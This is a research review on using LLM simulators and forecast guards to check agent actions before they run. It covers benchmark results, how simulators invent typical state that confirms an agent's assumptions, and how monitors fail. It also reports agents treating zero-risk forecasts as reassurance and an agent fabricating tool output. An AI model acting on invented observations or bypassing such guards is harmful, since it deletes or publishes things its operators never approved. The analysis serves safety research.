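| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

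Zhao and colleagues conclude that more prediction doesn't reliably improve safety, which is true of the results as a whole but understates the effect of the enforced design on workflows. There, the safety score rose for all four models, by between 5.8 and 10.1 points for three of them. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for Terra, and hardly changed for the other two.

In the household tasks, enforcement helped only Gemini, which rose from 20.4 to 33.0 percent. GLM fell 7.1 points, and Qwen and Terra fell slightly. Under enforcement, the share of Terra's attempted household actions that failed rose from 6.1 to 12.7 percent.

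Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues reran Qwen in the workflows with other models making the forecasts, and each rerun had its own baseline without prediction. The three baselines should have been equivalent, but their safety scores were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Terra's household results vary even more. When forecasts were optional, Terra never requested one, yet its rate of safe completion fell from 27.5 to 22.0 percent. Chance or the mere mention of a prediction tool in the prompt could explain the drop.

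Advice did little for safety overall. Agents asked for it in 25 to 47 percent of workflow runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of changing unsafe actions to safe ones was 0 to 20 percent. Advice raised Terra's workflow safety score the most, by 2.6 points, although Terra's correction rate was zero. It lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 to 5.9 points, whichever model made the forecast.

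Enforcement was expensive because it used many more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. The average workflow task used about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with enforcement, which is about 6.3 times the number used without prediction. In the household tasks, the ratio was about 3.2. These counts include the repeated history and every revision after a block. SafePred reported a smaller increase in its own test, from about 133,000 to 248,000 tokens per task.

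### Risks several steps away

A predictive guard is mainly useful if it can predict violations before they happen. To test whether models can do this, Zhao and colleagues gave seven of them the beginning of recorded runs and asked whether a particular later action would break a rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions in the workflows, counting the proposed one, and up to three in the household tasks.

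Recall, the share of risky actions that a model catches, often fell sharply after the first action, and so did agreement on which rule was at stake. Overall accuracy could stay fairly high because most actions were harmless. If 10 of 100 recorded actions were risky, a model that never gave a warning would be 90 percent accurate but catch none of the risky ones. The decline wasn't steady in every setting, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, kept relatively stable recall when it predicted directly.

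Predicting step by step didn't solve the problem. Whether it did better than direct prediction depended on the model, the measure and how far ahead the prediction went. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth workflow action, with the full rules available, the step-by-step method was more accurate overall but caught fewer risks. In this case, a developer choosing a method for a guard by accuracy alone would pick the one that misses more risks.

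Poor knowledge of the environment may not explain all of this decline. The reference answer was the action the agent took several steps later, so a predictor had to guess both how the environment would respond and what the agent would choose to do. For example, a model might sensibly expect the agent to remove personal details from a report before publishing it, but the forecast counts as a miss if the recorded agent published them anyway.

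The results also depended on which rules the predictors were given. Some had the rules for the task, some had rules extracted from other tasks and, in the household environment, some had only general safety advice. Zhao and colleagues report weak recall alongside high accuracy, especially when the household predictors lacked the task's own rules. A model can predict an outcome correctly but fail to flag it if it has no information that the outcome is considered harmful.

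### Forecasts with damaged content

If a guard works because its forecasts are right, damaging the forecasts should make the guard perform worse. Zhao and colleagues tested this with enforced prediction in the workflows. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, garbled its key phrases, or inverted the whole forecast by swapping safe and risky.

With Qwen, the inverted guard produced a safety score of 90.1, higher than the normal guard's 85.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. With Gemini, the inverted guard produced a perfect safety score of 100.0 and task completion of 4.7. This is likely because the inverted guard blocked the actions that the predictor considered safe, which were probably most of them. An agent that can hardly act has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is evidence of good forecasts only if the agent also completes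 its tasks.

Irrelevant text also raised Qwen's safety score, from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell to 71.9. In every alteration except inversion, the gate kept the predictor's original verdict, so it could still stop the right actions. But the agent received a useless explanation, which would make it harder to find an acceptable alternative and finish the task. Zhao and colleagues therefore go a little too far in taking this result as evidence that agents don't use forecasts faithfully, meaning that their decisions don't depend on what the forecasts contain.

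The effect also varied by model. Deleting, replacing or garbling the explanation raised GLM's safety score and lowered its task completion, as irrelevant text did for Qwen. For Gemini, the same changes lowered both. At least one of the three models therefore seems to have benefited from the content of the explanations.

### A forecast of zero risk

Zhao and colleagues also published excerpts from seven runs, including the agents' recorded reasoning. In three workflow cases, an agent prepared an action, asked for advice, received a risk score of zero and then carried out the same action.

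In one of these, the agent was about to file a compliance report and consulted the predictor because the filing couldn't be undone. The predictor found no private data and no unauthorized access. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule concerning a neighboring case. In another, an agent handling an appeal over a removed video took the zero score to mean that all the conditions for filing were met. The evaluator recorded an access violation there too. The excerpts don't establish that either filing was the violation. The agent may have accessed something earlier that broke the rule.

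In the last of the three cases, the agent wrote that a zero score "supports proceeding with the publish". It was right to go ahead, because earlier checks had supported publication and the evaluator found no violation. But the agent can't tell from a zero whether the predictor checked the relevant records and found them in order or never received them.

An enforced household run failed for a different reason. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the pour and recommended switching the strip off first, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's forecast still described the strip as live but scored the risk at 0.45, below the run's threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the pour, and the run failed both its safety check and its task. The guard's advice assumed that the strip could be switched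 off, which was sensible because most power strips have a switch. The agent's failed attempt corrected that mistake at once, and the run went wrong because the second forecast scored the risk too low.

These seven traces are qualitative and were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents take forecasts as reassurance. An agent's written reasoning also may not be the real cause of its choice. The wider workflow data put a rough limit on that frequency. Agents changed their next action after 88 to 95 percent of the consultations that Zhao and colleagues could link to a next action, so exact repetition was uncommon. Agents also anticipated some dangers without a predictor. For example, one switched off a fan before cleaning it because it expected a risk of electric shock.

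### Agents with an accurate simulator

Better forecasts won't help an agent that doesn't ask for them or can't use them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with nine models that process images as well as text. The agents navigated rooms, controlled a robot arm and played two grid games. On each turn, an agent could act or first try an action in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so none of its state was invented.

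Many agents seldom used the simulator. GPT-5 tried it at least once in 21 percent of runs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 percent, though Llama-4-Maverick did so in nearly every run. Access to the simulator slightly raised the average success of two models, left one unchanged and lowered the other six. Llama-4-Maverick, which used it most, dropped from 35 to 27 percent.

When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before every action, all nine did worse than with no simulator. GPT-5 fell from 47 to 38 percent and GPT-4o-mini from 27 to 4. Each simulation used up one of the 15 turns in a run, and GPT-4o-mini averaged about 12 simulations, which left it few turns to act. An enforced pre-action check that doesn't count against the agent's turns would avoid this problem, so these results don't predict how well one would work.

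But the agents also misused the simulator's answers, at a rate Qian and colleagues estimated at around 15 percent. Some agents misread a simulated result, and others kept replanning without making progress. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, though this may be partly because they called it more on harder tasks.

According to Qian and colleagues, the agents also tended to request only one future, using the simulator to verify a single guess when they could have compared several. This matters most in the study's second set of tasks, which asked questions about pictures, because a video generator produced the simulated scenes and could invent details. If an agent's first guess was wrong, a request to confirm it could return a plausible scene that matched the mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that best fits the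 observations. In the accounts case, the agent would ask what happens if all thirteen accounts belong to former employees and what happens if one of them runs a service. A forecast may share the agent's assumption even without a leading question, since the agent and the simulator work from the same visible context.

### Real consequences in place of predicted ones

Zhao and colleagues came closest to removing invented state from a pre-action check. In one workflow condition, they replaced the forecast with a trial run. The guard copied the current state into a sandbox, executed the proposed action there and checked the result against the safety rules.

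| Acting model | Safety with forecast | Safety with trial run | Completion with forecast | Completion with trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Real consequences made almost no difference to safety for Qwen and GLM. Gemini's safety score rose by 10.2 points, and it completed slightly more of its work. Zhao and colleagues stress that violations continued in all three cases and attribute this to later decisions that didn't preserve what the trial run had established.

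A trial run also shows only what one action does straight away, and some harm takes longer to appear. Even in a sandbox with a perfect copy of the company's accounts, deleting the thirteen accounts would succeed without an error. The failure would appear only when the next payroll job tried to log in, after the trial had ended. To catch it, the guard would need to run the payroll job as well, or have a rule against deleting any account that a scheduled job uses.

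None of these studies isolates the errors caused by invented hidden state. The trial run replaced both the predictor's guesses about hidden facts and its reasoning about what the action would do, so Gemini's gain could have come from either change. Zhao and colleagues' damaged forecasts test how the guard and agent respond to bad information, whatever the cause. In their test of distant risks, a miss could come from assuming a typical record, misunderstanding a rule or wrongly predicting the agent's next move, and the scores don't separate these causes. Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues compare whole guards, and Qian and colleagues' agents had an exact copy of the environment in the tasks where they acted. Benchmarks that score predicted states directly come closer to measuring these errors, but only if they include facts missing from the predictor's input.

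## Why might a simulator confirm the agent's own assumptions?

An inaccurate simulator can still expose an agent's wrong assumptions if the two make errors on different tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that among tasks containing an important exception, the agent overlooks it in 20 percent and the simulator leaves it out in 20 percent. If these errors are independent, the simulator includes the exception in 80 percent of the tasks where the agent overlooks it, and so exposes the mistake. If the errors always fall on the same tasks, the simulator never exposes the mistake, even though it is just as accurate overall.

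Four mechanisms could lead the simulator to make the same errors as the agent. The two may share expectations about typical environments. The simulator may treat the agent's request for something as evidence that it exists. It may also choose common values because they are plausible. The agent then receives whatever the simulator invents as an observation. Each mechanism can operate without the others, so switching to a different simulator model weakens the shared expectations but leaves the rest in place. The evidence for the mechanisms ranges from measurements of related behavior to arguments that don't depend on experiments.

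### Shared expectations

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they presumably form similar assumptions about what an accounts table contains. An agent that assumes unused accounts belong to people who have left probably learned this from the same kind of text that leads a simulator to fill the table with former employees. The overlap should be greatest when the same model acts as both agent and simulator, because the two then differ only in their prompts and in random sampling.

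The same model commonly acts as both agent and simulator. In Gecko, the model that plans the tool calls also writes the simulated replies, updates the record of the state and judges the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose this so that a stronger helper model couldn't account for the gains they measured. That control makes sense when measuring task performance, but in a safety test it means the simulator shares the agent's blind spots.

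The argument so far is reasoning, and the closest large body of measurements comes from question answering, where researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on several datasets. On HELM, a collection of benchmarks, each question had three wrong options, so two wrong models choosing randomly among them would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. If that pattern extends to simulators, replacing an agent's simulator with another leading model will help less as the models become more accurate.

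*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a well-written wrong option can attract nearly every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this when comparing pairs of models. It collects five answers from each model to every question and counts how often both models give the same wrong answer. Its baseline uses the two models' error rates and how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on that question. A simulator inventing an accounts table has no list of options, so these results don't estimate how often it would agree with an agent.

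In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues asked models to simulate a tool that records the return of a piece of equipment. Four of the six models whose answers they describe gave the equipment the same wrong status. That status was plausible for an equipment register but appeared nowhere in the tool's code, which was in the prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' general knowledge overriding the code. If four models can invent the same value even when given the correct rule, they could plausibly do so more often without one. But this is a single example of simulators agreeing with one another, and it doesn't show that an agent would have expected the same status.

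### The request as evidence

When a person types a command to open a particular file, the file usually exists, because people tend to know what is on their own computers. A language model that has read many such commands has good reason to expect the file to be there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state s after a history h and an action a is

Pr(s | h, a) = b(s) · Pr(a | s, h) / Pr(a | h),

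where b(s) is the belief before the action. Suppose half of all similar computers have the file, and people request it in 20 percent of sessions where it exists but only 1 percent where it doesn't. A request then raises the probability that the file exists from 50 to about 95 percent.

An agent that is guessing provides no such evidence. It knows only the history, so it is equally likely to make the request whether or not the file is there. In symbols, Pr(a | s, h) = Pr(a | h), so the two terms cancel and the probability stays at 50 percent. The user's instruction may be good evidence that the file exists, but it is already part of the history and shouldn't count again when the agent repeats it. A simulator that learned from people's commands could easily miss this distinction. The agent's guess would then make the file more likely to exist in the simulation, although the guess has no effect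 on the real disk.

The wording of a request can also convey an assumption to the simulator. Suppose the agent in the accounts case adds the comment "find accounts of people who have left" to its database query. A real database ignores the comment and returns every row that matches the query's conditions. A simulator processes the comment as part of its input, which can make it even more likely to fill the table with former employees.

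The Bayesian argument concerns how a model trained on human text is likely to respond. The prompts developers write for simulators also encourage them to confirm the agent's assumptions. Gecko requires a read request to return realistic values even when the record is empty, so whatever the agent asks to read is treated as existing. *FABRIC* (2025), in which models play both the user and the tools, instructs the simulated tool to check that the named tool exists and that the arguments are complete and of the right type. If they are, it must produce a realistic response "as if it were a real API". An account number in the correct format would pass these checks even if nobody had created the account, though the prompt also mentions empty results.

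In one ToolEmu run, the agent requested a missing "Crypto Addresses" note and the simulator wrote it. The user's instruction had also mentioned the note, so the agent's request wasn't the only cue. MiniMax-M2.7 made the opposite error in one EnvSimBench case, replying that a task did not exist although the state in its prompt listed it. Prompts and single cases can't show how often simulators return data for identifiers that don't exist.

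### Plausible values are common values

With no information about a particular company, the most plausible accounts table is an ordinary one. A simulator could still produce unusual tables occasionally if it sampled from the full range of possibilities, but developers often set it up to avoid this. They control the randomness with a setting called temperature, and a low temperature makes likely choices even likelier. If a model gives one word nine times the probability of another, a temperature of T changes the odds to

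9^(1/T) to 1.

If a model is choosing between two words and picks the less likely one a tenth of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds against that word rise to about 3.5 billion to 1 at 0.1. The effect on a payroll account is harder to calculate because a whole table depends on many words, but a lower temperature still makes the less likely values rarer.

A low temperature makes sense when a test has to be repeatable, because a test that passes one day and fails the next is hard to use. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) used a temperature of 0.1 for a simulator that replaces the services a piece of software depends on while developers test it. But when a developer is looking for rare hazards, a low temperature makes the simulator repeat its most likely output.

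Some published cases show a model choosing the common value when the real one was different. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, describe a world model that assumed a workspace variable common in automated builds had a value, when on the real machine it had none. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the results of a robot's actions as video, reports a similar error. In the recorded attempt, the robot failed to lift a milk carton, and the instruction to the model said that the attempt should fail, but the model generated a clean, successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model's training data, in which most of the recorded attempts succeeded. The explanation is plausible, but one episode can't confirm it, and a video model may favor common outcomes more or less strongly than a language model does.

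### From a guess to an observation

Suppose the agent does allow a 10 percent chance that one of the stale accounts runs payroll. It then queries the accounts table and sees twelve former employees. If the reply came from the real database, the agent should update its belief by

b′(s) ∝ b(s) · Pr(o | s, a),

where o is the reply. The list rules out a matching service account, so the probability of one falls from 10 percent to zero.

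A simulator without access to the company's table would be equally likely to write this list whether or not the real table contained the account. Pr(o | s, a) is therefore the same for every real state, and the agent's belief should stay at 10 percent. At most, the list reflects the simulator's assumptions about a typical company, which could be useful if they were more accurate than the agent's. But the agent does the calculation that would be correct for a real database, and so becomes certain without evidence.

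This follows from the definitions, but whether agents actually become overconfident is an empirical question, and the evidence for it is more limited. Zhao and colleagues' workflow traces include agents that took a zero-risk forecast as reassurance. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, lists a related failure in which the agent invents the tool's output itself. For example, the agent writes that it can't call the tools and will assume the log shows a refused connection, then treats this log as observed in its final answer.

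Reviewers in that study could detect the failure by searching for phrases such as "I'll assume" and checking whether a real tool message followed. Neither check works with a separate simulator, because its reply arrives as a tool message and the agent never writes that it is assuming anything.

A simulator can also invent facts about something the agent never asked about. In another EnvSimBench case, an agent requested an analysis of Toyota's stock. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that it had analyzed two stocks and added a full set of figures for Sony. Liu and colleagues warn that any later reasoning about Sony in that environment would rest on fabricated data.

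### Plans that succeed in the simulator

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) comes closer to measuring the overall result, using the board game Diplomacy. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, so each player is mainly uncertain about what the others will do. The agent played each game twice, once in a real game engine and once inside a language model that predicted the board. The experimenters then replayed the orders from the simulated game in the engine.

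When the language model wasn't given the other players' orders, the agent's plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were when replayed in the engine. The replayed plans also succeeded far less often than plans the agent had made in the engine. In a related test, the agent had the language model predict the board after each of several possible orders, then chose the best order. This helped mainly when the model was given every player's orders, so the missing information seems to have mattered more than any errors the model made about the rules.

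The result supports the general concern that a simulator can make a bad plan look good, but it doesn't show that the agent and the simulator shared an assumption about the other players. An agent adjusts its orders each turn to the current board, so orders fitted to an imagined board would often fail on the real one even if the imagined opponents were no easier to beat. Separating the two explanations would require recording what the agent expected the opponents to do and comparing it with what the simulator made them do.

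### How many simulations would reveal the account?

In the accounts case, if one company in ten has a live service account among its stale ones, a simulator that always shows the most common table will never include such an account, however often the developer runs it.

If the simulator instead draws its tables independently and includes the account with probability q, the chance that at least one of n tables contains it is

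1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Independent tables | Chance of seeing the account if q = 10% | Chance if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 29 | 95% | 3% |

If simulated tables include the account at the true rate of 10 percent, 29 tables give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the simulator includes it only 0.1 percent of the time, 29 tables give about a 3 percent chance, and the developer would need almost 3,000 to reach 95 percent. Repeating a simulation helps when a single draw happens to miss something, but it doesn't correct a simulator that generates that thing at the wrong rate.

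The developer also can't tell from the results which simulator they have. Suppose all 29 tables contain only former employees. A simulator with the true rate would produce this result about 5 percent of the time, and one with the 0.1 percent rate would produce it about 97 percent of the time, so the result is about twenty times more likely with the bad simulator. A developer who is unsure of the simulator should take 29 clean runs mainly as a sign that it rarely generates any other kind of account, and only slightly as reassurance about the company.

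Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the draws are independent. Zhang ran MIRAGE three times on 14 pairs of services, with and without the source code of the service being simulated. Of the 28 resulting pairs of scores, 26 were identical in all three runs, and the other two varied by a single test scenario. Zhang concludes that the failures were systematic and came from missing information. At a low temperature, a developer who runs 29 simulations may get roughly the same table every time.

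*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) makes a similar point about an agent that samples possible futures before acting. In its example, a driver is about to change lanes without being able to see the blind spot. If every sampled future shows an empty lane, the driver pulls out and may find another vehicle there. Estimating the uncertainty may take many samples, which can still miss an unlikely outcome. The samples may also differ for reasons unrelated to the blind spot, such as unpredictable traffic ahead.

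Kumar and colleagues propose letting the agent query the model directly for its estimate of the current state. If the estimate is uncertain, the agent can check the environment before acting. This would avoid repeated sampling, but a model that puts the chance of a payroll account at 0.1 percent would still report 0.1 percent.

### The cost of acting on a typical table

Suppose a successful cleanup is worth 1 unit to the company and a missed payroll costs 50. According to the typical table, deleting the accounts yields a gain of 1. The true expected value is

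0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1.

The typical table therefore makes the deletion look worthwhile when the company should avoid it. The deletion is worthwhile only if the chance of hitting the payroll account is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Even a simulator that reported its whole distribution would be misleading if that distribution put the chance at 0.1 percent, because the expected value would then appear to be about +0.95.

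A typical table can also discourage the agent from checking. Suppose a reliable lookup of each account's purpose reduces the plan's value by 0.1 units, and the agent deletes nothing if it finds a live service account. With the lookup, the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units on average, far more than deleting the accounts unchecked. But if the agent believes the typical table, it expects to gain 1 unit without the lookup and 0.9 with it, so the check that would have saved the payroll seems not worth doing.

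These numbers are invented, and with a loss of 5 instead of 50 the deletion would be worth +0.4 on average. The argument matters most for actions with small, frequent benefits and rare, large losses. Deleting records, changing permissions and sending payments often fit this description.

### Are typical values good enough?

A serious objection to treating typical values as a defect is that they are usually right. A simulator that left the payroll account out of its table would be correct about nine companies in ten. In Gecko, rehearsal with invented records slightly improved GPT-5-mini's performance on customer service tasks, which would be surprising if those records were consistently misleading.

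In MIRAGE, filling in typical values worked when the surrounding evidence largely determined the answer, but usually failed when the answer depended on stored records. Without the source code for the service it was imitating, the simulator reproduced the correct values in all six scenarios for one shopping cart, whose behavior was apparent from how other software used it. It succeeded in only 9 percent of scenarios for a service that managed existing user accounts, because it could not see which accounts the service already held. With the source code, it succeeded in every scenario for both services.

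The 9 percent figure shouldn't be taken as how often a simulator guesses hidden facts correctly, because many failures must have involved the format of the reply. Across all the services, a single example response raised the share of scenarios with correctly structured replies from 33 to 77 percent. A second shopping cart also did badly without source code, at 14 percent, so it is risky to predict from a service's purpose whether typical values will suffice.

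Being right nine times out of ten may be acceptable for everyday work, but a safety test has a different purpose. Zhang notes that the cases most likely to be missing from recorded traffic, such as rare errors and boundary conditions, are the ones that make testing valuable. Likewise, the hazards most likely to be missing are the ones that make a safety test valuable.

### Do simulators also make things look too dangerous?

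Simulators sometimes reject valid actions for invented reasons. Such a refusal contradicts the agent's expectation that its plan will work, so it is an exception to the claim that simulators confirm the agent's assumptions. But it doesn't help much in the accounts case. If the simulated database refuses the deletion because of a made-up rule about office hours, no account disappears and nobody learns that one of them might run payroll. The refusal can even hide the agent's mistake by ending the run before any damage occurs.

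Models also differ in how optimistic they are. *OptimismBench* (2026) asks a model for the probability that something will succeed and, separately, that it will fail. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, and systematic departures from that total show which way the model leans. The direction and size of the bias varied between models, and the choice of model mattered more than the language of the questions. Alignment training, which adjusts a model's behavior after its initial training, reduced the bias in all five Qwen models tested but made all four Llama models more optimistic. Not every simulator can therefore be assumed to lean toward success, although a model's stated probabilities may not match what it invents when it has to fill a table.

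A pessimistic model can still miss the particular hazard. General caution can also stop harmless tasks, as SafePred tended to do in DreamGuard's tests. In the accounts case, a guard that blocked every deletion would average 0, which is better than the −4.1 for deleting without a check, but the nine in ten companies with no payroll account on the list would never get their cleanup. An accurate warning would identify the possible service account, so the agent could look it up and continue if the list was safe.

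### Would a different model help?

Using a different model for the simulator should weaken the shared expectations, particularly if it comes from another developer. But it won't help when both models lack the same facts, such as which accounts a particular company has. Zhang retried 90 scenarios that Claude Sonnet had failed without source code, using Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 three times each. Together, the two models fixed 11. Providing the source code helped far more than using a stronger model, which suggests that the models mostly failed because they lacked the same facts.

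Combining several models by majority vote has a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so for most of the questions the vote got wrong, at least one model had the right answer and was outvoted.

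This is more encouraging for safety checks than it first appears, because an agent with access to the company's real table can investigate a minority view. A legal exam requires one final answer, and a vote can't identify which model is right. But if one model out of 15 warns that a stale account might run a scheduled job, the agent can look up the accounts instead of deciding whether to believe the warning. At the prices in the example, the lookup is worth paying for whenever the chance of a payroll account is more than about 0.2 percent.

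## How accurate are simulators, and do the benchmarks test invented state?

Researchers usually measure a simulator's accuracy by running an action in a real program and comparing the result with the simulator's prediction. This test is stricter than ToolEmu's validation, in which people judged whether flagged failures were realistic, because it can also reveal errors in runs that looked harmless.

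Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) describe *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* as the first quantitative test of this kind. They used 31 text games about everyday science, with tasks such as mixing paint or getting a bath to the right temperature. GPT-4 received the complete game state, the player's action and, in most conditions, the game's rules, and had to predict the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly at most 59.9 percent of the time.

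Wang and colleagues separated the direct effect of an action from the changes that follow in the environment. For example, if the player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the direct effect is that the sink is on, and the change that follows is that the cup fills with water. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1 percent of the direct effects correctly but at most 49.7 percent of the changes that follow. In the accounts case, the deletion is the direct effect and the failed payroll comes later, so a simulator could describe the deletion correctly and still miss the failure, even if it had information about the payroll account.

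At 59.9 percent accuracy per step, a simulator would get ten steps in a row right only about 0.6 percent of the time. This assumes that every step changes something and that errors are independent, and it counts a run as wrong after one mistake, even a trivial one. People did better than GPT-4 on a sample from five games that GPT-4 found especially hard. Four of the paper's authors averaged 80 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4.

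Two benchmarks from 2026 test models much newer than GPT-4, and these models are also far worse at predicting a change than at recognizing that nothing changes.

### Predicting changes from a complete state

EnvSimBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 400 samples from 167 small programs, such as a fund management system and a mobile login service. Each sample gives the simulator the program's full recorded state, a tool call and the tool's source code. The simulator writes the response that the agent would see and lists every change to the state. Liu and colleagues apply those changes to the old state and compare the result with the state the program actually produced. If any stored value is wrong, the whole state counts as wrong.

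The seven models got the state right in 32.5 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 42.3 percent (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B) of samples. Even these scores overstate the models' ability to predict changes, because nothing changes in 100 of the 400 samples, so a simulator that always listed no changes would score 25 percent. On the other 300 samples, the models scored between 10 and 23 percent.

| Fields that really changed | Samples | State right, lowest to highest model |
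|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

No model scored above 12 percent across all the samples with five or more changes. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive changes. In one sample, the program marks ten consecutive dates in a calendar as blocked, and a model that recognizes the pattern only has to list the dates. Five unrelated changes are harder to predict because each needs its own reasoning.

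Some of the failures were unavoidable, because many programs store the time of a call or an identifier generated from it, and nobody can work out those values from the code alone. Such fields appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failed samples with three or more changes. But they don't explain most of the errors. Even if those failures were counted as correct, GPT-5.4 would still get about 58 percent of all samples with three or more changes wrong, and DeepSeek about 70 percent.

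Letting the models reason before answering hardly helped, and they scored 39.0 to 43.5 percent overall. They were especially likely to miss new records. In the samples they failed that had three or more changes, they left out additions to the state 68 to 79 percent of the time. In the equipment-return sample described earlier, the program also creates a log entry. Most of the models whose answers Liu and colleagues describe updated some of the equipment's details but didn't create the entry. As with the missing payroll account, the simulator left out something the agent hadn't mentioned. However, the log entry followed from code in the prompt, whereas nothing in the accounts case indicates that the payroll account exists.

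### Correct responses with the wrong state behind them

An agent sees the simulator's response but not its state, so it can't notice a state error if the response is correct. Liu and colleagues report that the response was correct in 50 to 64 percent of the state errors by DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on samples with three or more changes. The paper's breakdown by number of changes mostly gives higher rates. For three to six changes, the rates are between 58 and 90 percent, except for Gemini's 23 percent at six. The true share may therefore be above 64 percent for some of these models.

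One of these silent errors occurred in a login service. The agent submitted a one-time password, and the real program accepted it and changed five fields. It set a flag to show that verification succeeded, stored the time, updated the attempt, marked the password as used and updated the session.

DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 all wrote the correct response and updated the attempt, the password and the session, but they did not change the verification flag or the time. The agent would therefore read that the login had worked, while the simulator's record contained a used password and no successful verification. If a later step depended on the flag, the simulator could reject the agent for a reason the agent couldn't discover. A grader that checked the final state could also fail an agent that had done everything right.

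Some silent errors do less damage. Qwen wrote the same correct response and got four of the five fields right, but its verification time was 34 seconds off. That also counts as a wrong state, although it would rarely matter.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made fewer silent errors, mainly because they often returned a bare message without the structure the program puts around it. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer where a mismatched response serves as a warning. This seems doubtful, because a developer can only detect the mismatch by running the real program, which the simulator was meant to replace. There would also be false warnings. On the 20 samples where the real call fails, Claude's state was always right, but its response matched only 15 percent of the time.

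### Refusals for invented reasons

EnvSimBench contains several examples of the invented refusals mentioned earlier. In one sample, an agent submitted three wildlife observations, and the program stored all three. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. Claude and MiniMax accepted the observations but stored wrong details.

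In another sample, an agent tries to mark a task as completed. The state in the prompt lists the task as "in progress", but DeepSeek returns a message that it is already complete. Gemini rejects the same call because of an unfinished dependency that it made up.

All of these invented rules are common in real systems. Many databases reject duplicates, and many task managers block a task until the ones before it are finished. Liu and colleagues think the models' general knowledge of such systems probably overrode the state they were given. If so, the refusals come from the same default reasoning that fills an accounts table with former employees, but here the typical assumption makes the action fail. Because these are selected examples, they don't show how often such refusals happen.

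### Rebuilding the state from the history

Unlike EnvSimBench, *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) requires the simulator to reconstruct the state. Each of its 1,632 items contains a history of actions and responses, followed by a final action whose result the simulator must predict. The items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Saban and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running the final actions.

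GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, passing 49.57 percent of the items. Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13 percent, and 631 items were solved by no model. Four Claude models scored lower than they might have because they refused many items. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent, almost always because Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks blocked the request. Saban and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is fair for judging whether a simulator is usable but makes these models' scores a poor guide to their accuracy. Such refusals could also hinder safety testing, where developers often want to simulate dangerous commands.

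The models differed on one business item whose final action checks whether certain resources may change status. The answer depends on a number called the resource's capability, which the system never displays. The simulator has to calculate it from 720 turns of history, during which one resource's capability changes 48 times after it is first set. Astra correctly calculated 89 and allowed the first request. Grok calculated 262. A resource with that value would be suspended, so Grok denied a request that the real system allowed.

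On the 76 items of this kind, Astra had the right capability for 84 percent of the requests and Grok for 4 percent. When Grok was wrong, its value matched an earlier value of the same resource 31 percent of the time, about five times the rate expected by chance, so it had probably missed some later updates. Grok usually applied the rules correctly to whatever number it had, so most of the difference between the two models on these items comes from keeping track of the state.

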